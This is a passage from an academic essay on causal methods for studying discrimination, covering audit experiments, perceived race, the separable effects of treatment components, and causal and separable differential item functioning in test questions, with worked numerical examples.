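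Marcellesi's last objection is about why the employer perceives her as an A. Anyone who denies that race is a cause can't say it's because she is an A. They have to point to a feature that is merely correlated with being an A, such as skin color. But then, Marcellesi argues, the employer is discriminating by skin color and not by race, so he will underpay some dark-skinned Bs and pay some light-skinned As in full.

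We could test whether Marcellesi is right by showing the employer convincing proof that a dark-skinned worker is a B. If her pay goes up, the employer cared about race and was using skin color as evidence. If it stays the same, he cared about skin color. Changing a perception can therefore distinguish two kinds of discrimination that Marcellesi expects it to confuse. His question about where the perception comes from is still a good one, though. If race is a matter of ancestry, the worker's ancestry helped produce her skin color, which led the employer to classify her as an A, so it would be strange to deny that her race contributed to the wage gap.

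### The name as a signal

Weinberger thinks experimenters change the name because it is a *signal* of race, and that the effect they measure is an effect of race itself. His account has a category C, a signal S that reliably tracks it, and an outcome Y. The experimenter changes S from the value it would have if the person belonged to one group to the value it would have if they belonged to the other.

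Using names to signal race differs from an ordinary intervention, such as a lottery for tutoring. If an experimenter gave applicants names drawn from a dictionary, the names would be independent of race, but an employer could not infer race from them. "Lakisha" signals race because, outside the experiment, parents who choose that name are usually Black.

Weinberger's account explains why researchers don't need to know how many people sat on the hiring committee, or when each of them first thought about the applicant's race. It also explains why a photograph should reveal the same bias as a name if both convey the same information. Describing the experiments in terms of perception leaves these points unclear. The account also covers Grogger and Ridgeway's well-known study of traffic stops, which compared stops by day with stops after dark, when police can't easily see who is driving. Darkness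 blocked the signal of group membership without making anyone look like a member of a different group.

He has another reason for keeping race in the causal diagram. In Pearl's hiring example, race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. How an employer perceives an applicant's race today can't explain why she left school ten years ago, so replacing "race" with "perceived race" would leave an arrow to qualifications that makes no sense.

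The two accounts differ on whether a White applicant suffers racial discrimination when an employer rejects him because the employer mistakenly believes he is Black. If perceived race is what matters, he does. Weinberger is willing to require in his model that the perception be accurate, and he accepts that on this view the applicant was not a victim of racial discrimination, though he grants that this is controversial. He argues that laws against discrimination respond to a society in which people usually identify race correctly, and that mistakes are not our main concern. That may be a good way to choose what to study, but the applicant still lost the job for the same reason a Black applicant would have.

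Signals also become hard to separate when the employer meets the applicant. Weinberger discusses a faulty test of sex discrimination in which a man and a woman come to an interview in the same dress. The employer will react very differently to the dress on the man than on the woman. Or suppose that a Black candidate loses the job because he made an "inappropriate" joke. Even if the joke was the only difference between him and the White candidate, whether it counts as inappropriate may depend on who tells it. Weinberger also says that his proposal gives no way to distinguish race from class. A researcher who chooses the names has already made some assumption about how to separate the two.

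### What people perceive when they perceive race

The joke raises a difficulty that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) think is present even on paper. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, they imagine an anthropologist, Ursula, who visits a society that believes in witches. Officially, a witch is anyone who weighs less than a duck, but people expect witches to have warts and pointed hats. Ursula shows them a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. Some viewers see her with the hat and warts, others without, and Ursula records who screams.

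The first group saw a witch casting a spell with a wand, and the second saw a woman waving a branch and talking to herself. If perceiving a witch only meant thinking that she weighs less than a duck, both groups would have seen a woman do the same thing.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race works in a similar way. They cite an experiment in which people took a push to be violent when a Black man did it, and were less likely to do so when the man was White. Applied to a prosecutor who reads an arrest file, their argument goes roughly as follows:

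1. Perceiving someone's race brings with it beliefs about that group, including how often police arrest its members.
2. These beliefs affect what the other facts in the file mean to the prosecutor.
3. So two files that differ only in the stated race can differ, for the prosecutor, in much more than race.
4. So we can't tell whether the prosecutor's response to them is discriminatory until we decide how a prosecutor ought to treat those facts, given what race means in that society.

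*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, the 2020 paper behind the earlier example of arrest records, also studied real charging decisions. It found that prosecutors charged Black and White people at similar rates when their charges and numbers of prior arrests were the same, and concluded that perceived race had limited effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this conclusion assumes that equal records call for equal treatment. If police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, five prior arrests are a less reliable guide to a Black man's conduct than to a White man's, and a fair prosecutor might charge the Black man less often. Someone who accepts this would not have considered a higher charging rate for White people discrimination against them, and might be troubled that the study found similar rates.

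For the same reason, they reject the usual distinction between discrimination by the prosecutor and the accumulated effects of earlier discrimination. Years of unequal policing helped create the associations a prosecutor has when he reads that someone is Black, so his perception already reflects earlier discrimination.

The argument does not undermine the experiments, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that testing for discrimination is neither impossible nor misguided. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the names caused the gap in callbacks, whatever they brought to employers' minds. The step from "the name made a difference" to "the employer discriminated" needs a moral premise. In hiring, the law has largely supplied that premise. Kline and colleagues quote federal guidance that forbids employers to base hiring decisions on stereotypes about race, so an employer who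 rejects Lakisha because he associates being Black with poverty can't defend himself by saying that poverty was part of what he perceived. People agree much less about what a prosecutor should infer from a list of arrests.

Step 2 is also a claim about psychology, and it may hold more strongly in some settings than in others. Employers may reward a good résumé less when it has a Black-sounding name, which is what we would expect if they interpreted the same credentials differently. But Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest a simpler explanation, that busy employers stop reading when they see the name.

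Leavitt draws a less skeptical conclusion from the same observation. If a cue changes what a prosecutor believes about an arrestee's neighborhood as well as his race, the experiment still measures a well-defined effect, the combined effect of every belief the cue changed. The researcher just can't choose which beliefs change. Leavitt also doesn't think that isolating a single belief is always desirable. He describes a French experiment that compared responses to Muslim and Christian job applicants, both of Senegalese origin, to separate religion from origin. Fewer employers would have responded positively to the Muslim applicant. But the public debate in France is mostly about Muslims whose families came from North Africa, and the experiment left them out.

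### Disadvantages that no perception explains

Résumé experiments give both groups the same qualifications, so they can't detect any disadvantage the applicants faced earlier. Even a perfect experiment would detect only $2,000 of the $7,000 Eva lost.

Greiner accepts this limit in *Timing Is Everything* and explains when it matters. Treating the first perception as the start of the treatment works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened before. The law usually excuses employers this way, so a firm may prefer an applicant with more education even if other people's discrimination left another applicant with less. We may not want to be so lenient with a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students say they are less interested. Earlier stereotypes probably shaped those interests, and we might want the university to help change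 them. A study that compared only equally interested men and women would then leave out part of the injustice.

Some unfair decisions don't involve perceiving anyone's group. A bank that charges more for loans in mostly Black neighborhoods needs only the address to set the price. Changing the banker's belief about a borrower's race would not change that price, even though most of the borrowers who pay more are Black.

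The New York algebra question about bicycles and tricycles is an even clearer case. Its writer had never met Ana, and a grader can check her answer against a key without any opinion about her first language. An essay marker, by contrast, may see a name at the top, and researchers could swap those names as they do on résumés. On the algebra question, though, if we convinced everyone at the examination board that Ana was a native English speaker, she still wouldn't know the word "tricycle". To find out how many points she lost because of the word, we would have to change the question or teach her the word.

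## Dividing group membership into components that can be changed

Teaching Ana the word "tricycle" would give her something that native speakers of English usually have, without making her a native speaker. Someone could change this *component* of her language status without changing the rest. We can therefore ask which components of group membership affect the outcome, and by how much, instead of asking what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group.

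### Race as a bundle of sticks

Sen and Wasow take this approach to race, which they describe as a "bundle of sticks" that researchers can take apart. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, quotes Vox's examples of sticks: skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status. Nobody can assign race as a whole, but a housing program could assign families to neighborhoods by lottery.

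Studying one component also makes timing less of a problem. If the treatment is a move to a new neighborhood at age ten, a researcher can adjust for a child's earlier test scores without causing post-treatment bias. Sen and Wasow call such studies partial solutions. They recommend choosing components that are relevant to the research question, open to change and closely correlated with race. Some surnames are very strongly correlated with race. About 90 percent of people named Washington are Black, and 98 percent of people named Yoder are White.

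They propose two research designs. One exposes a decision-maker to a racial cue, as the résumé experiments did. The other compares members of the same racial group who differ in one element. The unit is the decision-maker in the first design and the person who has the element in the second. Sen (2012), in *Essays on Causality, Race, and the Law*, had already argued that studies of race need to be clear about the unit. In one of her studies, which uses the first design, the American Bar Association gave minority and female nominees to federal courts lower ratings than White and male nominees with similar education, ideology and experience. Unmeasured confounders could explain part of the difference.

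Skin tone suits the second design because it varies widely among people whom everyone classifies as Black. Abramitzky, Conway and colleagues (2023), in *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone*, studied African-American siblings between 1870 and 1940. In the population as a whole, men with darker skin had lower incomes because their families had had fewer opportunities and resources. Men perceived as African American faced similar discrimination whatever their skin tone. *Colorism Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion from more recent surveys, which suggest that Black Americans face a general penalty for being Black rather than one that grows with darker skin.

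Skin color can play a part in racial discrimination even when comparing people with different skin colors shows no effect. Suppose an employer in 1900 pays two dollars a day to men he takes for White and one dollar to men he takes for Black, and judges race partly by skin color. Two brothers whom he takes for Black earn the same, however much their skin differs, so comparing them gives an effect of zero. A third brother, light enough for the employer to take him for White, earns twice as much. The effect of one component of race can therefore depend on the others, and effects measured one at a time need not add up to the effect of all the components together.

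A suntan changes skin color but not ancestry or family. In a study that Sen and Wasow use as an example, people whose skin tans were less likely to have a job after weeks of strong sun. People whose skin doesn't tan showed no such effect, so sunny weather alone can't explain the result. However, the effect appeared only among men. Few employers would mistake a tanned White man for a Black man, so the result may reflect skin color more than race.

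### Parts, proxies and judgments

Weinberger objects that the metaphor does not explain how the sticks relate to the bundle or which sticks belong in it. He thinks this is a problem even for résumé experiments. If a name were simply a part of race, it would be unclear why experimenters replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" and not with "Gertrude". He regards the name as a signal of race, or a proxy for it, rather than a part of it.

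Sen and Wasow could answer that they ask for elements correlated with race, which rules out the switch to "Gertrude". But employers can infer race from a name because of that correlation, so Sen and Wasow would be conceding most of Weinberger's point. *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), an early and mostly friendly response, similarly suggests that researchers manipulate the conditions in which people encounter race rather than the elements themselves.

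Both criticisms fit the first design better than the second. A child who lives beside a busy road may get asthma from the fumes, regardless of what anyone infers from her address. If her neighborhood is part of what it means to be Black in her city, it is better described as part of her race than as a proxy for it.

Rose argues that race lies in the judgment of an observer, who uses traits as evidence, and is not a composite of those traits. He cites an experiment in which people were more likely to classify a face as White when it appeared above a suit and tie than above a janitor's overalls. A single trait can affect a decision in two ways. An employer who hears an accent may take the applicant to be Black and reject him for that, or may worry that customers won't understand him. Comparing applicants with different accents measures both effects together, and only the first is discrimination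 by Rose's definition.

It is also hard to hold one component fixed without changing the others. Rose adjusted the wage gap between Black and White Americans for education, location and aptitude scores. The gap shrank, but so did the differences between the two groups in speech and skin shade. A researcher who meant to remove only differences in qualifications would therefore also have made the groups more alike in the traits employers use to judge race.

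### A cigarette without nicotine

The metaphor gives no method for working out how much each stick contributes. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, give one for treatments in general, using an example about cigarettes from Pearl.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns smokers to keep smoking or to quit. Researchers record who has high blood pressure after one month and who has had a heart attack after three. A manufacturer then finds a way to remove all the nicotine from tobacco. We want to use the old trial to predict how many heart attacks smokers would have if they switched to the new cigarettes.

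We assume that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other ingredients have no effect on blood pressure:

- smoking → nicotine → high blood pressure → heart attack
- smoking → other ingredients → heart attack

We also assume that nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. In the trial, everyone who smokes gets both components and everyone who quits gets neither. Replacing one treatment with its components is called *treatment decomposition*. The following results are invented.

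| | Share with high blood pressure | Heart attacks per 1,000 people with high blood pressure | Heart attacks per 1,000 people without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 40% | 20 | 10 |
| Quitters | 20% | 12 | 7 |

Overall, 14 in 1,000 smokers and 8 in 1,000 quitters have a heart attack. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes should have high blood pressure as often as quitters do, and otherwise face the risks of smokers. Then 20 percent of them have a risk of 20 in 1,000 and 80 percent have a risk of 10 in 1,000, which makes 12 in 1,000 overall. With X = 1 for smoking, X = 0 for quitting, Z for blood pressure and Y for a heart attack, the calculation is

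Σ_z E(Y | X = 1, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X = 0)

We can estimate the heart attack rate for people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes even though nobody in the trial smoked one, a failure of positivity that would usually prevent an estimate. Data from smokers give the first factor in the formula, and data from quitters give the second. The same method gives 9 heart attacks per 1,000 for people who get only nicotine, perhaps from a patch.

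Suk and Lyu write A_D for the component that acts through a mediator D, and A_Y for the component that acts on the outcome directly. In this example, A_D is nicotine and A_Y is everything else, although Suk and Lyu reverse these labels in their retelling. Y(a_Y, a_D) is the outcome a person would have if the components were set to those values, where 1 means present and 0 means absent.

| What people get | A_Y | A_D | Heart attacks per 1,000 |
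|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cigarettes | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Nicotine-free cigarettes | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Nicotine alone | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The *separable direct effect* changes A_Y and holds A_D fixed:

E[Y(1, a_D) − Y(0, a_D)]

The *separable indirect effect* changes A_D and holds A_Y fixed:

E[Y(a_Y, 1) − Y(a_Y, 0)]

When we give the effect of one component, we have to say whether the other is present. The direct effect is 4 heart attacks per 1,000 without nicotine (12 − 8) and 5 with it (14 − 9). The indirect effect is 2 if people also get the other ingredients and 1 if they don't. We can therefore divide the total of 6 heart attacks per 1,000 that smoking causes into 4 + 2 or 5 + 1.

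### One hypothetical world at a time

A *single-world intervention graph* is a causal diagram redrawn for one imagined intervention. To draw it, we split each variable that we set into two halves. One half is the value the person would have had anyway, and it keeps the incoming arrows. The other half is the value we choose, and it keeps the outgoing arrows. The graph for nicotine-free cigarettes looks like this, with a slash between the halves:

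- smoking → usual nicotine / no nicotine → blood pressure → heart attack
- smoking → usual other ingredients / other ingredients present → heart attack

No arrow crosses the slash. Blood pressure and heart attacks are now potential outcomes in the same world, where everyone smokes nicotine-free cigarettes. The graph still shows what people would have smoked otherwise, so we can check for confounding. If researchers had only observed people, stress might have led some to smoke and also harmed their hearts. Arrows from stress to both smoking and heart attacks would then connect the two sides of the slash.

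The natural direct effect of smoking depends on whether a smoker would have a heart attack if he smoked but had the blood pressure he would have had after quitting. To observe this, we would have to make him quit, measure his blood pressure, return him to his original state, and then make him smoke while keeping his blood pressure at the earlier reading. Robins and Richardson point out that returning someone to his original state is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death.

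Under the assumptions about nicotine, the risk in this thought experiment equals the risk with nicotine-free cigarettes, 12 in 1,000. We can test the prediction about nicotine-free cigarettes by giving them to a random sample of smokers, though the trial might be unethical and its participants might differ from those in the first trial. No experiment that sets only smoking and blood pressure could test the prediction about the natural direct effect. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which Pearl's model gets that effect wrong even though it correctly predicts the results of all such experiments.

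The decomposition therefore lets a follower of Holland accept Pearl's calculation without giving up "no causation without manipulation", because the manipulation is removing nicotine. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses the same approach to separate the effects of surgery from those of anesthesia. Patients can have an anesthetic without surgery, such as for a scan, but hardly anyone has major surgery without an anesthetic.

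### Conditions on the components

The method works only if the components add up to the original treatment. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) states this as a requirement that setting both components to the same value a has the same results as setting the treatment to a:

Y(a, a) = Y(a) and D(a, a) = D(a)

If a third component also affected the outcome, giving people only the two listed components would not reproduce the effect of the treatment. In the cigarette example there is no third component, because we defined the second as everything except nicotine.

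The components must also affect the outcome through separate paths. In the cigarette example, nicotine must affect the heart only through blood pressure, and the other ingredients must not affect blood pressure at all. Suppose that tar raises blood pressure, so that 30 percent of people on nicotine-free cigarettes have high blood pressure instead of 20 percent. They would have 13 heart attacks per 1,000 people, one more than we predicted, and a large enough trial would reveal the mistake.

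Or suppose nicotine makes people sleep badly, and poor sleep raises blood pressure and also harms the heart in other ways. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still measure the effect of removing nicotine, but we could no longer call this the effect through blood pressure. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) argues that separable effects cannot be interpreted as mediated effects when the treatment influences a confounder of the mediator and the outcome. A health department deciding whether to ban nicotine might not mind, but this matters much more to someone who thinks an effect on a test answer is fair if it runs through ability and unfair otherwise.

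### Components of gender and race

Most earlier work on dividing a treatment into components studied treatments that people can assign, such as cigarettes and cancer drugs. Suk and Lyu extend the method to gender and other attributes that nobody can assign. They ask how a woman would have done if particular components, such as her experience or skills, had changed in a way typical of men, rather than how she would have done as a man.

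The two approaches need different data. Sen and Wasow's second design requires members of one group who differ in the component. In the cigarette trial, nobody smokes without getting nicotine, and Suk and Lyu likewise assume that group membership completely determines the component. That assumption is hard to believe when the component is a skill, since some women have skills that are more common among men. It is more plausible when the component is the experience typical of a person's group rather than the amount of experience a particular woman has had.

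Researchers also can't easily tell when a list of components is complete. Suppose a researcher divides being male into the word on Eva's application form and a boy's upbringing, and that having both would raise her offer to 45,000 dollars. If she would have been offered 47,000 dollars had she been male from conception, the list omits something worth 2,000 dollars. In the cigarette example, we could check for a similar omission by putting the nicotine back and seeing whether heart attacks return to 14 per 1,000. But nobody can observe the offer Eva would have received as a man, so the researcher has nothing to compare the 45,000 dollars with. Adding "everything else about being male" would complete the list, but nobody could assign that component, and it would be as ambiguous as gender was.

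For race, it is no easier to show that one component can be changed alone. Income helps determine where a family lives, and the neighborhood affects which school a child attends and how she speaks, so changing one component usually changes several others. Robins and Richardson expect that trying to describe the interventions will sometimes show that they are "quite a stretch".

A manufacturer can settle some of these doubts about cigarettes by making one without nicotine. For gender or race, someone has to use knowledge of schools or employers to argue that the listed components are the right ones and that no other component affects the outcome. This argument is easier when the outcome is narrow. Many things about being a woman could affect Eva's pay, but far fewer could affect her answer to one mathematics question if she already knew the mathematics.

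## Finding the causes of unfair test questions

An examination board that wants to know whether Ana lost her mark because of the word "tricycle" usually has only the answer sheets and a record of each student's group. It can look for questions that English learners get wrong more often than other students who are equally good at algebra. Many testing programs routinely run this check for gender and ethnic groups. But a question can fail the check for many reasons, and researchers have tried several ways of finding out which reason applies.

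### Differential item functioning and impact

A test question shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF, if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Write Y = 1 for a correct answer, Θ for ability and A for the group. A question has DIF if, at some level of ability θ,

P(Y = 1 | Θ = θ, A = a) ≠ P(Y = 1 | Θ = θ, A = a′)

*Impact* is a real difference between the groups in the ability that the test measures. Either can produce a group gap. Suppose that 30 percent of English learners and 60 percent of other students are strong at algebra, that the rest are weak, and that they answer two questions as follows:

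| | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question: strong students correct | 80% | 80% |
| Plain question: weak students correct | 40% | 40% |
| Plain question: all students correct | 52% | 64% |
| Tricycle question: strong students correct | 60% | 80% |
| Tricycle question: weak students correct | 20% | 40% |
| Tricycle question: all students correct | 32% | 64% |

The 12-point gap on the plain question is all impact, because equally able students do equally well on it. The gap on the tricycle question is 32 points, of which 20 are DIF. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) points out that a gap of zero would not prove a question fair. If the English learners had been better at algebra than their classmates, their ability could have hidden the harm done by the wording.

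Holland helped develop the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a standard way to detect DIF. It sorts students by total score, compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer among students with similar scores, and pools the comparisons. Another common method, logistic regression, can also detect a disadvantage that changes with ability.

This was consistent with Holland's own rule, because a DIF flag is only an association. It means that equally able students from two groups performed differently on a question, which could be due to the wording, the students' schooling or how hard they tried. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017) note in *Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?* that expert reviewers sometimes can't find any reason for a flag.

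A question can also be flagged without being unfair. Suppose an algebra exam includes one question about reading a graph, and one group has had less practice with graphs. Students in that group may do worse on the question than other students with the same total score. If the exam is supposed to cover graphs, the question is measuring something it was meant to measure.

### Measuring ability with the other questions

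Researchers cannot observe ability directly, so they estimate it from the rest of the test. They use questions called *anchor items* to put both groups on the same scale, and the method works only if these items are fair.

Wallin and Huang show how choosing a bad anchor can mislead a researcher. For example, one group's true advantages at equal ability on a five-question test might be 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, measured in log odds. On this scale, an advantage of 0.8 would raise a 50 percent chance of a correct answer to 69 percent. If a researcher picks the fifth question as the anchor, and so assumes that it is fair, she will overestimate this group's ability by 0.8 and conclude that the first three questions are biased against it by the same amount. The fourth will also seem biased against it, by 0.2.

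Her account is wrong, but it predicts exactly the same answers as the true one, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. One remedy is to choose the scale that makes the total amount of DIF across all the questions as small as possible. This gives the right answer here because three of the five questions are fair. It can fail if most of the questions favor the same group.

This is a serious problem for English learners. If every question on a mathematics test used equally difficult English, the language could lower their scores by the same amount on each one. A DIF analysis would then flag no questions, and the English learners would appear to be worse at mathematics.

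### Matching students who took different versions

Researchers can get closer to a cause by comparing students who are alike in background as well as in ability. Liu and colleagues used propensity scores to compare the English and French versions of a mathematics test taken by 822 Canadian eighth graders, 281 of them in French. They matched the students on nine variables, including the number of books at home, their parents' education and their confidence in mathematics.

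They analyzed two questions in detail, one asking for the perimeter of a square with an area of 100 square meters and the other for the area of a triangle inside a square. Before matching, both showed DIF in favor of the French version. Among students with average total scores, the odds of a correct answer in French were 1.43 times the odds in English for the perimeter question and 2.66 times for the triangle question. With the matching method that made the groups most alike, the ratio for the perimeter question fell to 1.08, which chance could easily explain, while the ratio for the triangle question fell to 1.99 and remained highly significant.

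Liu and colleagues also calculated that an unmeasured confounder would have to roughly double a student's odds of taking the French version to overturn the result for the triangle. They took this as a sign that the result was fairly robust.

But what students had been taught is an obvious candidate, and none of the nine variables measures it. The students came from British Columbia, Ontario and French-speaking Quebec, and in most cases their school determined which version they took. Going to school in Quebec must have raised a student's odds of taking the French version far more than twofold. If schools there taught more geometry, or taught it earlier, their students would have done better on the triangle question however good the translation was.

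Wu and colleagues analyzed 25 questions from the same 822 students. Seven questions showed DIF before matching. Seven also did after matching, but the perimeter question was no longer among them, and a question that had seemed fair was. Wu and colleagues conclude that DIF is neither necessary nor sufficient for bias, which they define as DIF that remains when the groups have similar backgrounds.

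The conclusion is sound in principle, since a confounder can hide a difference as well as create one, but one added question on the list is weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues ran two significance tests on each question, and at the usual 5 percent level, 50 tests would produce two or three false alarms even if every question were fair.

They also stress that what counts as a confounder depends on what the test is for. They matched students on time spent on mathematics homework because they wanted to compare "pure" ability. If they had wanted to compare achievement, they would not have matched on homework, since doing homework is part of how students achieve.

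Wu and colleagues say they are "attributing" differences to test language, not showing that it caused them, because nobody had assigned the students to groups. This seems too cautious for test language, which an examiner could assign to bilingual students by lottery. The worry is more natural for gender or ethnicity. Liu and colleagues warn that matching may make little sense for such groups, because it would remove the differences between boys and girls that researchers usually want to study.

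### Causal DIF

*Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs*, which Suk and Lyu published in February 2026, treats group membership as the treatment. It defines *causal DIF* as the difference in how a question works between two hypothetical worlds, one where people belong to one group and one where they belong to the other. If the groups also differ in ability, we have to hold ability fixed. For example, we would compare Ana's answer as an English learner with the answer she would give if she were not an English learner but were just as good at algebra.

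Stating the causal question helps a researcher decide what to adjust for, which is not obvious even when ability is known exactly. Suppose an English learner and a native speaker are equally good at algebra. The English learner had more trouble following the lessons, so she probably had some other advantage, such as parents who could pay for a tutor. If family income also helps students answer the question in ways other than improving their algebra, it will partly offset the harm done by the word "tricycle", and comparing equally able students will understate that harm. The researcher therefore has to compare students with the same income as well as the same ability.

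But causal DIF requires two interventions that nobody could carry out, one on Ana's group and one on her ability. Suk and Lyu concede this in their paper on separable effects, already posted in January 2026, where they write that calling such variables causes is "often confusing and unhelpful" for anyone who wants to know what to change. Their alternative, *separable DIF*, replaces the group with components that someone could change.

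### The basketball question

The first example is an algebra question about basketball from a 1980s SAT, the American college admissions test. According to a 1989 report by Rosser, about 27 percent more boys than girls answered it correctly, the largest difference on the test. This figure compares all boys with all girls, so it measures a group gap rather than DIF.

Suk and Lyu assume there is no impact, meaning that boys and girls are equally good at algebra. They then look for a component of gender that affects the answer but is unrelated to what the test should measure. They choose exposure to sports that boys mostly play and call it A_Y. An experimenter could change A_Y by giving some students a short lesson on the rules of basketball and giving others an irrelevant lesson.

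Write Y(a_Y) for the answer a student would give if her exposure were a_Y. The question has *simple separable DIF* if, at some level of ability,

P(Y(a_Y) = 1 | Θ = θ) ≠ P(Y(a′_Y) = 1 | Θ = θ)

In other words, students who are equally good at algebra would do better on the question if they all had one kind of exposure than if they all had the other.

The assumption of equal ability is doubtful here. Suk and Lyu support it with a 2008 study of gender differences in mathematics, but students choose whether to take the SAT, so the boys and girls who take it could differ in ability even if boys and girls in general do not. Suk and Lyu also assume that exposure to sports is the only irrelevant part of gender that could matter, and say it is difficult to imagine others. But boys might also have been more willing to guess, which would help on every multiple-choice question, and most of all on a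 hard one.

### The tricycle question

Trouble following lessons in English can hold back a student's algebra, so the tricycle question involves impact as well as possible unfairness. Suk and Lyu divide English-learner status into vocabulary (A_Y), which affects the answer directly, and the ability to follow lessons in English (A_Θ), which affects the answer only through the student's algebra.

Write Θ(a_Θ) for the ability a student would have after lessons she could follow to degree a_Θ. The question has *general separable DIF* if, at some level of ability,

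P(Y(a_Y, a_Θ) = 1 | Θ(a_Θ) = θ) ≠ P(Y(a′_Y, a_Θ) = 1 | Θ(a_Θ) = θ)

The two sides differ only in vocabulary. Both describe the same students, those who would reach ability θ after the same lessons. *Conditional separable effects* (2020) defines effects of this kind for medicine, where researchers may want to know how a drug affects quality of life among patients who would survive.

To estimate general separable DIF from ordinary test results, Suk and Lyu need five assumptions:

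- *Consistency.* A word learned in a lesson has to help as much as a word learned at home, and one student's vocabulary must not affect another's answer.
- *No unmeasured confounding.* Among students with the same background, their group is unrelated to how they would answer, and to the ability they would have, under given values of the components. For this question, the background variables are family income and immigration history.
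- *Positivity.* Students of each background have some chance of being in either group, and of having the ability in question in either group.
- *Separate routes.* If someone set the two components independently, vocabulary would not affect algebra ability, and the ability to follow lessons would not affect the answer except through algebra.
- *Perfect tracking.* Every English learner has a small vocabulary and trouble following lessons, and no other student has either problem.

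The assumption of separate routes is hard to defend for components as broad as these. A student who can't follow her teacher's English will probably also struggle to read a long question, even if she knows the algebra. A student with a small vocabulary may not know what "twice as many" means, which will also hold back her algebra. The assumption is much safer if A_Y is only the knowledge of how many wheels a tricycle has, since not knowing this would hardly slow anyone's progress in algebra.

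### Estimating the effects

Under these assumptions, a researcher can estimate separable DIF by comparing the two groups at the same ability and background. Suk and Lyu test for simple separable DIF in four steps:

1. Estimate each person's ability from the anchor questions.
2. Fit a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees to estimate how an effect varies between people. It uses each person's answer, group, background and estimated ability.
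3. Use the forest to compute an estimate of the effect for each person, with a correction for errors in the forest's predictions.
4. Fit a straight line to these estimates, with ability on the horizontal axis, and test whether the line could be zero everywhere. If not, the question has DIF.

General separable DIF requires a different procedure, because the groups differ in ability:

1. Estimate ability from the anchors, allowing for the difference between the groups.
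2. Fit a model that predicts the answer from group, ability and background. Suk and Lyu use Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small decision trees and also show how uncertain the predictions are.
3. Choose a range of ability levels, such as 13 evenly spaced ones. At each level, compare the predicted answers for the two groups among people with the same background, then average over backgrounds. Backgrounds in which that level of ability is more common count for more.
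4. Test the average at each level, with a stricter standard to allow for the number of tests. If any level passes, the question has DIF.

Suk and Lyu tried both procedures on simulated data, repeating each condition 500 times. The table shows how often each procedure flagged DIF when there was none and when the component had the same effect, in log odds, at every level of ability.

| Number of people | Simple, no effect | Simple, constant effect | General, no effect | General, constant effect |
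|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 46.8% | 0.2% | 12.6% |
| 2,000 | 3.8% | 79.4% | 0.4% | 33.8% |
| 4,000 | 2.8% | 97.4% | 0.2% | 78.0% |

Both procedures rarely flagged fair questions as unfair. The general one was too conservative. Its false alarm rate was far below the 5 percent its standard allows, and with 1,000 people it missed the unfair question about seven times out of eight. It detected more of them when the effect varied with ability, but still found only 21.8 percent with 1,000 people.

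The size of the effect these figures refer to is unclear. The main text gives it as 0.5 in log odds, which would lower a 50 percent chance of a correct answer to 38 percent, but an appendix gives it as 1, which would lower the chance to 27 percent.

The figures in the table also depend on knowing everyone's true ability. When Suk and Lyu estimated ability from 30 anchor questions instead, the general procedure's success rate with 4,000 people fell from 78.0 to 69.2 percent. They also kept only simulated people whose components matched their group, which guaranteed perfect tracking. The simulation shows how well the procedures work when the assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether those assumptions hold for real students.

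### The study of 2,200 adults

Suk and Lyu also applied the simple procedure to data from 2,200 American adults who had taken a 12-question mathematics test. Keller, Wong and colleagues had collected the data for *A new four-arm within-study comparison*, to check estimates from observational studies against a randomized trial.

They looked at two word problems. Question 8 gives the price of a taxi ride for the first quarter mile and for each additional quarter mile, and asks for the price of a 3.5-mile ride. Question 10 gives the price of a dozen books and asks how many a supplier must sell to make a profit of 50 dollars. Someone who doesn't know that a dozen is twelve can't answer it, however good they are at arithmetic.

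The standard tests showed DIF on both questions, favoring people with a stronger English background. Suk and Lyu then adjusted for household income and whether people had finished college, and still found an effect (p = 0.003 for question 8 and p = 0.012 for question 10). They conclude that vocabulary caused the difference and recommend revising both questions.

The p-values show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how large the effects are. They also don't rule out a problem with how ability was measured, which Suk and Lyu estimated from only the other ten questions. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) explains that adjusting for an estimate of a trait does not remove all the confounding that the trait causes.

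This could produce DIF on a fair question. Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of people with large vocabularies and 50 percent of people with small ones are strong at mathematics. People who are strong at mathematics answer the question correctly 90 percent of the time, and those who are weak at it 40 percent, whatever their vocabulary. A short test then classifies people as strong or weak at mathematics and misclassifies 20 percent of each.

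Of the people the test classifies as strong, 94 percent of those with large vocabularies really are strong, compared with 80 percent of those with small vocabularies. The first group answers the question correctly 87 percent of the time, and the second group 80 percent. The question therefore appears to have a DIF of 7 points among people with the same test result, although vocabulary doesn't affect anyone's answer.

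Suk and Lyu acknowledge that errors in estimated ability may affect their results. They suggest repeating the analysis with many plausible values of each person's ability, which would better reflect the uncertainty. But these values have to come from a model that allows people with large vocabularies to be better at mathematics on average, or the same bias could remain.

### Which component made the difference

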